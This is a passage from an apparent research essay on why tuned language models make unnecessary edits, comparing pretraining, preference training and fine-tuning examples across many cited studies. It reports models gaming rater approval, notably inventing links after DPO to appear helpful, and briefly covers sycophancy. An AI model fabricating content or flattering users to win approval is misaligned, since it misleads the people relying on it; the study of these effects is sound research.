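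Hallucinated links are the closest parallel to over-editing. After DPO, the model added many more links when users asked for help with sensitive topics, and almost all the links the researchers checked were invented. Goodfire concludes that the model had learned what helpfulness looks like to a rater. Preference training could produce unnecessary rewrites in the same way, because they also show effort that a rater can see without checking whether it helped.

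The "rater" in this case, however, was usually a GPT model or a rule that always selected the larger model's answer, not a person, so the preference-training explanation doesn't depend on human taste. For example, if larger models tend to make more extensive edits, that rule would reward those edits too.

Bhalla and colleagues' results on sycophancy are a reason not to blame preference training for every bad behavior. They expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic, but it already scored high on standard tests after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO changed the score only slightly. The clear increase was limited to praise for users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. Without the earlier checkpoint, they could easily have attributed all of the sycophancy to preference training.

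### When the competing answers are edits

The main weakness of this case is that most of the biases were measured on answers to questions. A question about the health benefits of exercise comes with no source text to preserve, so a long answer can't erase anyone's wording. An editing prompt includes the source, and a reward model might give a lower score to an edit that departs from it. A bias towards long answers doesn't show whether reward models do this.

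Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. They built preference data for grammar correction comparing minimal edits with fuller rewrites. For each sentence, they collected human corrections and the output of existing systems, then had GPT-4o write one minimal correction and one fluent rewrite that kept the meaning. Three language models judged pairs of these corrections, and the researchers kept 2,400 pairs on which all three agreed.

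Four people then judged 100 pairs, including some on which the language models had disagreed. When a rewrite was paired with another kind of correction and at least three of the four people agreed on which was better, they chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time. The language models chose it 66.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 83.3% corresponds to a reward difference of 1.6, eight times the one in the illustration above.

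The percentages imply only 12 such pairs, and that raters preferred the rewrite in 10 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 98%. The result also leaves out pairs on which people couldn't agree, where any preference was presumably weaker. Every source sentence contained at least two errors, so we can't tell from the study whether raters would also reward changes to an already correct sentence. Still, the result points in the same direction as the small human studies that Davis and colleagues cite.

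Another of Ryu and colleagues' results bears on whether raters can see what an edit has lost. They tested the three language models on an older set of corrections that people had already compared. The correction that most of the models rated more fluent matched the human choice 81% of the time. The one they rated more faithful to the source matched it only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The human labels appear to be overall judgments, so people's choices probably followed fluency and had little to do with faithfulness.

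People can judge faithfulness when asked to. In the new set of pairs, the annotators rated it separately, and on the pairs the researchers kept, the language models' judgments matched theirs in 21 of 25 cases. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in general preference data, where format biases were weaker in a dataset whose GPT-4 judge had scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately than in datasets that recorded only an overall preference.

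People don't always favor the bigger edit to code. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always found the patch with fewer unnecessary changes easier to review. So the argument that preference training causes over-editing depends on what model developers ask raters to judge. A rater looking for the more helpful answer may reward the 60 extra lines, but one who has to review the patch probably won't.

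Training a reward model to accept good rewrites can also make it slightly worse at telling good minimal edits from bad ones. Ryu and colleagues trained versions of their reward model with and without rewrites in the preference data. Including rewrites made the model about 2 percentage points more accurate at comparing a rewrite with a conventional correction. But it became less accurate at comparing two conventional corrections, by 2.3 points on one set of human judgments and 3.7 on another.

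None of these studies shows that preferences between edits cause a chat model to over-edit. A direct test would be to find the preference pairs in which a rewrite was preferred to a smaller edit, swap their labels, and repeat DPO from the same starting model. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes this kind of experiment for a harmful behavior that emerged during DPO in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. If over-editing fell sharply after the swap, the preference pairs would be the likely cause. If it stayed at the level of the fine-tuned model, it would have to come from earlier in training. For code repair, researchers have already varied the reward.

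## Two further explanations, from raters' taste and from training examples

If raters have a typicality bias, meaning a preference for familiar wording, then the fluency prior and preference training both cause over-editing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed this bias in *Verbalized Sampling* to explain why tuned models repeat themselves. In their example, five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke about a flat tire.

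Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to think that easily read text is more truthful. Raters could therefore favor familiar wording without noticing it.

### Measuring the taste for familiar text

The main evidence comes from a set of ratings that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *HelpSteer*. About 200 people in the United States scored some 37,000 model answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness score. They then used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure how probable each answer was, and fitted the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward made of two parts:

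r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how well the answer does its task, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity, which would be zero if they didn't care about it. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. Raters preferred an answer one standard deviation more typical than the alternative 59 to 60% of the time.

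The researchers also checked four other preference datasets, one of which used GPT-4 as the judge. The preferred answer was more probable about 54 to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. They couldn't match these pairs for correctness, so part of the difference may be because better answers are also more probable.

Even the matched pairs leave some doubt, because the researchers matched them only on correctness. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63 in the HelpSteer ratings, and Wang, Dong and colleagues themselves measure a text's coherence by its average probability under a base model. Some of α may therefore reflect raters' reasonable dislike of muddled answers.

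The reasons raters give for their choices show little sign of a taste for style. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted the explanations that annotators had written for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the dataset's criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. The dataset's developers attribute this to their instructions to focus on substance. But someone who finds familiar wording easier to read would probably call it clear, so these explanations can't rule out typicality bias.

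### From a taste to a power

The effect on the model follows from the solution for ideal preference training, in which the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). With the two-part reward, this becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)) / β)

Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the two factors combine:

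π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

If two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels when we compare them. Their new odds are then the old odds raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes this exponent larger than 1, which strengthens any preference the reference model had between them.

Suppose the reference model is three times as likely to give one of two equally good answers as the other. The table shows what happens to that ratio with α = 0.57 and three values of β. *SmolLM2* (2025), which documents the training of a small open model, reports a β of 0.5, and the earlier example of rewriting used 0.1.

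| β | Exponent, taking α per answer | 3 to 1 becomes | Exponent, taking α per token | 3 to 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 5.6 to 1 | 1.006 | 3.02 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 10.5 to 1 | 1.011 | 3.04 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | about 1,570 to 1 | 1.057 | 3.19 to 1 |

The two right-hand columns correct for a mismatch in the argument. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their derivation uses the total log-probability of the answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so the matching coefficient is 0.0057 instead of 0.57, and the sharpening almost disappears.

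The bias can still matter a great deal, because training chooses between kinds of answers as well as between two particular ones. An answer one standard deviation more typical gets 0.35 more reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of giving that kind of answer by about 33. So the measured taste is strong enough to change how a model writes, but it works more like an ordinary reward for familiar wording than like the large exponents in the table.

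The derivation also assumes that preference training starts from the same model used to measure familiarity, but training usually starts from a fine-tuned model. If raters' taste follows the base model's probabilities, preference training would multiply the fine-tuned model's probabilities by a power of the base model's. This would pull the fine-tuned model's wording partly back toward the base model's.

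### When the source is in the prompt

In the formula, familiarity depends on the prompt, and an editing prompt contains the source text. So the most probable answer to "fix the comma" may well be the same text with a different comma. In that case, typicality bias makes the model copy more of the source.

Suppose the reference model makes the minimal edit 80% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from 100 different rewrites, each with a probability of 0.2%. Suppose also that raters consider all these answers equally good. With an exponent of 2, the minimal edit has a weight of 0.8² = 0.64, and the rewrites together have a weight of 100 × 0.002² = 0.0004. The probability of a rewrite therefore falls from 20% to 0.06%.

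Sharpening increases over-editing only where a change was already the most likely output. Typicality bias could make Zhou and colleagues' prompted base model more likely to change the correct sentences it already changed, but it could equally make the model more likely to copy the ones it left unchanged.

For the bias to cause over-editing more generally, raters have to judge the familiarity of the edited text on its own. The reward then contains α log p(y), with no source text in the condition, and the result is

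π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × p(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

This gives extra weight to the language-model term of the noisy-channel score. In the example of the two cities called Suzhou, the famous city was 1,300 times as probable without the source as the one the writer meant. Suppose that a model with the source in its prompt gives the original odds of 1,000 to 1 over the famous city. If α/β is 0.5, those odds shrink to 28 to 1, and if α/β is 1, the famous city is favored by 1.3 to 1. A rater who had never heard of the smaller city could prefer the famous one in good faith.

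This affects short texts more, because each word makes up more of the average. In a six-token sentence, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average and a β of 0.1 give an α/β of 0.95, which is almost enough for the model to change the text to put Xiaoming in Jiangsu.

### Do raters look at the source?

The HelpSteer ratings can't settle this. They include rewriting tasks with the source text in the prompt, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues don't report a separate α for those tasks. The average HelpSteer prompt was also about 2,500 characters long, so checking an answer against it took some effort. In Ryu and colleagues' results, people's choices between corrections followed fluency and not faithfulness, which suggests that raters often neglect the source.

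Model judges may do the same. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score grammar corrections that people had already rated. The model's score minus the human score correlated with the correction's probability, at 0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for Llama 2, so both judges tended to overrate probable corrections. But the researchers calculated these probabilities with the source in the prompt, so the experiment can't separate corrections that were probable because they were fluent from those that were probable because they stayed close to the source.

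The other task, in which the same judges rated sentences that put facts from a database into words, is more informative. For fluency, which a judge can assess from the sentence alone, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.20. For coverage of the facts, which requires checking the database, they were 0.40 and 0.24. Judges seem to rely partly on how plausible an output looks when they should be checking it against its input. These were weak judges by current standards, and the difference for Llama 2 is small.

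More recent model judges share some tastes too. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that they have a large common preference for model-written text and no detectable extra preference for their own. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) finds that post-training barely increased the taste for predictable stories in the two model families it studied. Developers who use model judges to build preference data could pass on a shared taste without involving any human raters.

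If raters respond to the average familiarity of a text, typicality bias could also explain additions, which lower the noisy-channel score. For example, a repaired function might have 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a model might add 300 tokens of routine validation code at −0.3 each. The program's total log-probability would fall from −100 to −190, but its average would rise from −1.0 to −0.475. With α = 0.57, the reward would rise by 0.30, and raters would prefer the longer program in 57% of comparisons. These numbers are invented except for α, which comes from general chat answers, so this is only a possible explanation for GPT-5.4's 60 lines.

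On this account, both causes contribute to over-editing. The pretrained pull toward fluent text determines which wording the model moves toward, and preference training determines how far it moves.

### Examples that teach a model to deliver a finished text

The remaining explanation attributes over-editing to the polished example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, rather than to the prior or raters. These examples may teach a model that every editing request calls for a finished product. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe the default behavior of coding models as closer to producing a robust solution than to finding the smallest patch, although they don't trace it to training examples.

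Some open datasets show what editing examples contain. *SmolLM2* describes SmolTalk, a collection of 1.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. About 88,000 of them, or 8%, come from two sets of rewriting tasks. For the larger set, with 56,200 examples, the tuned model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote emails, tweets, LinkedIn posts and notes in the voices of invented people, then rewrote them. Nobody had planted errors in these texts, so the model was rewriting text that was probably already fluent.

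These answers may be right for their prompts, which asked for a rewrite. But a model trained on them may also rewrite text when someone asks for a correction. None of SmolTalk's 13 components is devoted to proofreading, though its general conversations may include some. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of training datasets, classifies both rewriting sets as "precise instruction following", a label that would fit minimal edits better.

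Developers have a good reason to include such data. The SmolLM2 team added datasets for rewriting, summarizing and following detailed constraints to a set of conversations. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, then rose from 35.5 to 48.2. Much of the gain may come from the constraints dataset, which contains instructions modeled on those in IFEval. A higher IFEval score also doesn't show whether the model preserves a source text.

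Examples written by people can have the same slant. *RewriteLM* (2023) uses Wikipedia revisions and bases each instruction on the editor's summary of the change. Its developers selected long edits with substantial changes, excluding the small corrections that Wikipedia's editors constantly make. For *CoEdIT*, Raheja, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained an editing model on 82,000 examples with instructions such as "Make the sentence simpler". Such instructions describe the text the user wants but don't specify how much of the original to keep.

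### Examples in which nothing should change

At least one influential method removes examples in which the source is already correct and the answer repeats it. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the base version of GPT-3 invent tasks and answer them, which produced about 82,000 examples. Their filter removes examples whose answer repeats the input. This makes sense for most tasks, because copying a question doesn't answer it. But when the task is to correct a sentence that has no errors, the filter removes the right answer and keeps a needless rewrite.

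It is unknown how many examples this removed, and none of these works reports what share of its editing examples leave the text unchanged. Raising that share is an obvious way to try to reduce over-editing.

Cleaning the data may not help, and it could make the slant worse. *CoachLM* (2023) reports on a revision of instruction data in which 43.7% of the revised answers mainly gained depth or supporting explanations. Such additions may improve an answer about exercise, but someone who asked for a corrected sentence would also get an explanation they didn't ask for.

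Fine-tuning has no built-in pull toward typical text, so it would not produce the habit with every set of examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, measures how often two answers from the same model match, relative to how often two people's answers match. Before fine-tuning on answers to social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models gave matching answers too often, typically at 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. With more than about 3,000 fine-tuning examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys.

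With fewer examples, the Qwen model that had started closest to the human rate first became much more repetitive, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. The direction of the change also varied in a test on computer programs, which measured similarity between programs instead of exact agreement. Two Gemma models started out less varied than human programmers and two Qwen models started out more varied, and fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level.

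The researchers also prove that the gap in agreement can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore become about as varied as they are. But variety doesn't measure edit size, since a model that always returns the source and one that always makes the same needless change are both perfectly uniform. In editing too, a fine-tuned model's habits depend on its examples, its starting point and the amount of data. If fine-tuning causes over-editing, we should be able to trace it to the examples or to a shortage of them.

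The examples can reflect how the model that wrote them was trained. GPT-3 was a base model when it wrote the Self-Instruct answers, so its pretrained pull toward fluent text could have shaped them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already gone through preference training when it wrote rewrites for SmolTalk. SmolLM2 learned from those rewrites and then went through DPO on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that preferred answers tended to be more probable. If SmolLM2 began to over-edit after supervised fine-tuning, the examples would be the immediate cause, but Qwen's preference training could be the underlying one.

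## What comparisons between base and tuned models show

The obvious way to test whether tuning causes over-editing is to give a base model and its tuned version the same text and request, then compare how much each changes the text.

A base model continues text instead of following instructions. Given "Fix the grammar in this paragraph" and a paragraph, it may write the next paragraph, a second exercise or an imaginary forum reply. These outputs differ a great deal from the source, but none of them is over-editing.

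*RewriteLM* shows how badly this can distort a comparison. It tested versions of Google's PaLM 2 on 1,629 rewriting requests and measured the edit ratio, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the source. It also used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported the output.

| Training of the PaLM 2 model | Edit ratio | Support from the source |
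|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on rewriting examples | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Rewriting examples, then reinforcement learning with a general reward model | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| The same, with rewriting preferences added to the reward model's training | 0.29 | 0.96 |

The base model changed more words than the source contained. The developers attribute this high edit ratio to hallucination, which is consistent with the model's low support score. Because the model was mostly failing at the task, its edit ratio is not evidence that base models are pulled toward fluent text or that tuning fixes over-editing.

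### Making the comparison fair

The usual remedy is to show the base model a few worked examples so it can infer the task. Raheja and colleagues tested untuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models on text editing with and without such examples. They also included a baseline that returned the source text unchanged, which shows the score a system can get without editing.

However, worked examples also show a model how much to edit. *Exploring Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) compared prompts asking for minimal edits with prompts asking for fluency edits. Edit sizes for the two kinds of prompt were more similar with examples than without, which the researchers attribute to the examples. If a base model and a tuned model are both given ten examples of minimal edits, they may behave alike whatever their training. If only the base model is given the examples, the comparison changes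 the prompt as well as the model.

Another option is to give both models a text to continue, but this format isn't neutral either, because it suits base models better. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts. The base models continued the texts, but the tuned models tended to treat them as tasks, answering questions in them, summarizing them or rating them, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style.

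Whatever the format, researchers need to check that each model can do the task. Zhu and colleagues calculate edit size only for repairs that pass the tests. Otherwise, a weak model that returned the buggy program unchanged would appear not to over-edit. This filter creates a smaller problem, because a weak model's few successes may be mostly on easy bugs. When Zhu and colleagues compare models with and without reasoning, they use only the bugs that both versions fixed. A comparison of base and tuned models should do the same.

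Tuned models also need to be checked for whether they prefer a story to the same words in random order. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran this check before having base and tuned models judge stories. Every model passed when asked which version was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed but all five tuned models failed. One of them, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A study that asked only about creativity and skipped the check could easily have mistaken this failure for a change in taste.

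### Edit size after different kinds of tuning

The tuned models in the *RewriteLM* table could all do the task, so their edit ratios are easier to compare. The choice of examples for supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference. Fine-tuning the same base model on rewriting examples produced edits about twice as large as fine-tuning it on general instructions. The developers had chosen the rewriting examples for their substantial changes, and these examples had an average edit ratio of 0.97.

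Reinforcement learning with a general reward model then raised the ratio only from 0.25 to 0.27. Adding preferences about rewriting raised it to 0.29, even though the fixed rule that produced those preferences counted a rewrite as bad if it changed too little. These results fit the training-examples explanation better than the preference-training one, at least for this model and these data.

But these larger edits weren't over-editing, because the requests called for substantial changes, such as making a text more formal or expanding it. People who carried out the same requests had an average edit ratio of 0.71, and by that standard all the tuned models changed the text too little.

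The same models' results on sentence correction are more worrying. *RewriteLM* also reports results on JFLEG, a set of learners' sentences with fluent human corrections. One of the scores, GLEU, measures how closely an output's wording matches those corrections. Returning the source unchanged scores 40.5. The model fine-tuned on rewriting examples scored 40.4, and the version also trained with the rewriting preferences scored 22.9.

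A second score, which separately measures how well a system adds, keeps and deletes words, fell only from 57.0 to 55.0. The two results suggest that the final model still made many useful changes but also made others that the human correctors had not. If so, a preference for large rewrites carried over to a task that needed smaller ones. The developers do not report edit ratios for JFLEG, though, so we can't rule out other causes, such as extra text around the corrected sentence.

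This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring edit size by training stage. It supports the claim that preference training can cause over-editing if the preferences favor large changes, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference data have this effect, because most developers don't mark small edits as failures.

### A chat model inside a spelling corrector

The closest direct comparison on a task that calls for minimal edits suggests the opposite. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (Qiao, Zhou and Li, 2025) builds on the noisy-channel system that put the wrong Suzhou in the sentence about Xiaoming. In one experiment, Qiao and colleagues replaced the system's base model, Baichuan2 7B, with its chat version.

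| Test sentences | False positives, base | False positives, chat | Recall, base | Recall, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of Chinese | 8.3% | 2.7% | 55.8% | 45.1% |
| Official documents | 1.6% | 1.2% | 89.1% | 59.1% |
| Novels | 14.9% | 4.5% | 37.0% | 19.0% |

With the chat model, the system changed about two-thirds fewer correct sentences in the essays and novels. In the official documents, the difference was probably one sentence, since the published rates for that test are in steps of about 0.4 points. The system also missed more errors in all three tests. At face value, this counts against the view that tuning makes models over-edit, because the tuned model left more correct text alone.

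But Qiao and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the model. The base model ran without a prompt and saw only the output so far, while the chat model apparently received a prompt that contained the source and asked for a correction. They attribute the loss of recall to this prompt, which they think biased the model toward correcting errors and weakened its ability to judge fluency.

We can work out roughly what the prompt would do on its own. The noisy-channel score for a correction *y* of the source *x* is log p(y) + log p(x | y). With the source in the prompt, the language model supplies log p(y | x) instead of log p(y). By Bayes' rule, an accurate model's log p(y | x) equals log p(y) + log p(x | y) minus a constant, so the new score is

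log p(y) + 2 log p(x | y) − constant

The system now counts the evidence from the source twice, once through the prompt and once through the distortion model. Before, a character that sounded the same replaced the original only if it was about 42 times as probable. If the prompted model treats typing errors as the distortion model does, the replacement must now be 42 squared, or about 1,750, times as probable. The famous Suzhou was only 1,300 times as probable as the one the writer meant, so the system would keep the original.

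A higher threshold reduces both false positives and recall, which is what happened. The same shift could therefore have occurred even if chat training had not affected the model's editing. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test the base model with the prompt and the chat model without it, and Qiao and colleagues report neither test.

The task also leaves little room for the kind of over-editing people complain about in chatbots. It fixes the number of characters and heavily penalizes dissimilar ones, so even a chat model with a strong tendency to polish could hardly reorder a sentence or add a clause. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about needless character changes, but very little about fluency edits.

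### When writing becomes more predictable

Studies of free writing are better controlled, because several open model families have released a checkpoint after each stage of training. However, these studies provide less direct evidence about over-editing. If tuning strengthens the pull toward typical text, tuned models should write more predictable prose than their base versions even when they have nothing to edit.

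Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr (a chat model built on Mistral 7B). Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Every checkpoint received only the writing prompt followed by the word "Response", so the format stayed the same across training stages. They then used the other family's base model to compute the average surprisal of each story's tokens.

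| Stage | OLMo-2, change in surprisal from base | Zephyr, change in surprisal from base |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | −7.7% | no such stage |

For Zephyr, the outside reader's probability for a typical next token rose from about 12% in the base model's stories to 21% after supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo-2, it rose from about 15% to 18%. In both families, the whole increase appeared with supervised fine-tuning, and the slight drops after DPO are too small to mean much.

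This result is hard to reconcile with typicality bias. If raters prefer text that is probable under a base model, DPO should have made the stories still more predictable to a base model, and it didn't. Nik Khah and Bahreini also compared how predictable each story was to the family's final model and to its own base model. After DPO, stories continued to become more predictable to the final model relative to the base model. Preference training seems to have given each family a more recognizable style without making that style more ordinary.

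Some of the fall in surprisal may reflect better writing. One of the base stories repeated its own prompt and stopped in the middle of a sentence. In a follow-up, the researchers tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr's final model without lowering their quality. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. One described a river that "hasn't existed for centuries" as missing from a map. Choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories also yielded broken ones. So a more predictable story may have lost an odd but good phrase or a mistake, and average surprisal can't distinguish the two. The same problem arises in editing, where a model has to remove errors without removing unusual wording.

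Tuning barely changed how the same checkpoints judged other models' stories. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, no tuned model's preference for the more predictable one exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten prompts, and the true increase could be as large as five points for the pairs that differed most. Still, the models had learned to write more predictably without learning much of a preference for predictable writing. By analogy, a model that learned to imitate rewritten text could habitually rewrite without rating the rewrite above the original.

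None of the judges, base or tuned, could reliably tell when a story answered a different prompt. They chose the right story in only 50 to 70% of such pairs. This matters if developers use small models to judge edits, because a judge must similarly compare the output with what the user supplied to notice an unnecessary change.

### Where variety disappears

Variety is another measure of the pull toward typical text, because a model that always chooses the most typical way to say something should give similar answers to the same prompt. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety in 13 versions of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning.

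Olmo 3 is useful for this comparison because its developers trained several versions from one base model. The Think version was trained to reason at length before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions were trained without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
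|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss of variety in Instruct and almost none of it in Think. Karouzos and colleagues explain this difference mainly by the state of each model when DPO began. Think had already lost most of its variety through fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. Instruct had learned from a wider range of sources and still had some variety left. The same training method can therefore look harmless or harmful depending on the model's earlier training.

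Instruct's fine-tuning began from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, not from the base model, so its −38 is the net result of a large loss followed by a partial recovery. The two versions also used different examples and preference pairs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Still, the results show that preference training doesn't cause all of the narrowing.

The RL-Zero result suggests that rewarding correct answers doesn't have to reduce the variety of a model's answers much. However, the RL-Zero versions solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, and part of their greater variety came from making more varied mistakes.

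Tuned models can lose diversity by giving fewer wrong answers or by narrowing the range of correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate these effects by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the models had narrowed the range of correct answers. On one of the two coding tests, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost diversity had come from wrong programs.

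They also checked whether Think's answers had lost variety because of its answer format or because of what it had learned. When they suppressed its reasoning, its accuracy fell sharply on many tasks, but its answers became no more varied, so the loss was in the model's weights rather than its answer format. Qiao and colleagues' spelling experiment has no equivalent check, which makes its result hard to interpret.

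### Base models as imitators of style

Milička and colleagues' experiment comes closer to editing, because the models were supposed to continue a human text and match it. They compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next, using six dimensions of style from corpus linguistics, such as how narrative a text is and how much it relies on the reader knowing the situation. Style also varies within a human text, so they measured each model's deviation against the normal difference between two halves of the same human text.

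In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched human writing best. Its average deviation was comparable to the difference between the two halves of the human texts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. The tuned version of Llama failed completely on some texts. Most models shifted the style in similar directions, for instance toward more informational prose and more explicit references.

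That counts against the strongest form of the pretraining explanation. If pretraining alone pulled every output toward typical prose, the largest base model should have gradually lost the author's style, but it mostly kept it. However, texts from the base model davinci-002 shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. A base model that has learned the statistics of memoirs will use rare words about as often as memoirs do, so its pull toward fluent text needn't make its prose bland. When correcting text, however, the model has to choose between the words it finds likely and the words already on the page. Good results in continuation therefore don't show that a base model would leave a correct sentence alone.

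The prompts also differed, since only the tuned models received an instruction, and the prompt alone can have a large effect on style. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction and, separately, with the long system prompt that ChatGPT had used. With the long prompt, the model's style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short one. Some of the apparent difference between base and tuned models could therefore come from telling a model that it is an assistant.

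Base models trained without model-written text are also becoming harder to find. Milička and colleagues chose davinci-002 partly because it predates the widespread use of such text in pretraining, but they could not rule it out for Llama 3.1. A base model trained on many polished chatbot answers may have picked up their habits before tuning. Comparing it with its tuned version would then underestimate the effect of tuning on earlier models. The study's comparison in Czech failed because most of the base models could not produce usable text.

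Comparisons across model generations are even harder to interpret. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for news stories from a headline and the first three words. Tuned models from 2024 used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than base models from 2023. But three other differences between the groups could have contributed: only the Llama and Mistral families appeared in both, most of the newer models had been trained on far more text, and the newer models were prompted to write as professional journalists.

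The vocabulary result also conflicts with the one from Olmo 3, where the range of wording usually stayed the same or increased after tuning, even as the meanings converged. The tasks and measures differ too much to say which result is more typical.

Em dash use shows how much a tuned model's style depends on its developer. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by 12 tuned models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two Llama models used none. A sample of published human essays averaged 3.2, with individual essays ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

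Freeburg also compared Llama 3.1 8B with its base version. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and tuning removed them instead of making them more frequent. The base figure comes from only ten samples, so it may represent a handful of dashes, and comparing only the first and last models can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. But Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO increased em dashes in their Olmo 3 experiments. Together, the two results suggest that tuning can push the same feature in either direction, so there is no reason to assume that it always increases the size of edits.

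### From style to edits

No published study seems to have given models a task that calls for minimal edits and measured edit size after each stage of ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues track edit size during reinforcement learning, but their reward penalizes large edits, so the experiment tests whether training can remove over-editing, not where it comes from. Most of the current evidence about training stages concerns style, which is only a proxy for over-editing.

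A story prompt contains no text to preserve, so a model's stories may not show how it edits. Copying a source and inventing a plot are different tasks. A model that writes very predictable stories may still return a user's paragraph with only a comma fixed, and a model with a lively, varied style could replace every plain sentence it is given.

Variety can even fall when over-editing falls. Suppose someone asks a model 16 times to fix one comma. A perfect editor returns the same text every time, so its outputs have no variety. A model that rewrites the paragraph differently each time produces a lot of variety but is much worse at the task. If tuning turned that model into a perfect editor, it would stop over-editing, and Karouzos and colleagues' measure would show a severe loss of variety.

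The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, since the checkpoints are public and Zhu and colleagues have described how to create programs with known minimal fixes. Researchers could avoid part of the format problem by preparing a minimal edit and a rewrite of each source, then measuring the probability each checkpoint assigns to them after the same prompt. A base model would still need a prompt with enough context to establish that the task is editing, but researchers wouldn't have to extract an answer from its output.

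This would also make it possible to estimate how strongly preference training rewards a rewrite. In the formula for ideal preference training, the log-odds of R over M change by

(r(R) − r(M)) / β

between the fine-tuned checkpoint and the preference-trained one. If the log-odds rose by 2 and β was 0.1, the rewrite would have had a reward advantage of 0.2, as in the earlier illustration. A change close to zero would suggest that the habit, if the model had it, came from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. Real training only approximates the formula, and one prepared rewrite can't represent all the rewrites a model might produce, so the estimate would need many examples.

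Such a study should also test each checkpoint with and without a preservation instruction, because training can change what a model does by default before it changes what the model can do on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, demonstrated this by training models to favor one side on questions about values and testing them at many points during training. Each question described an everyday decision and offered two reasonable answers, such as one that put the individual first and one that put the group first.

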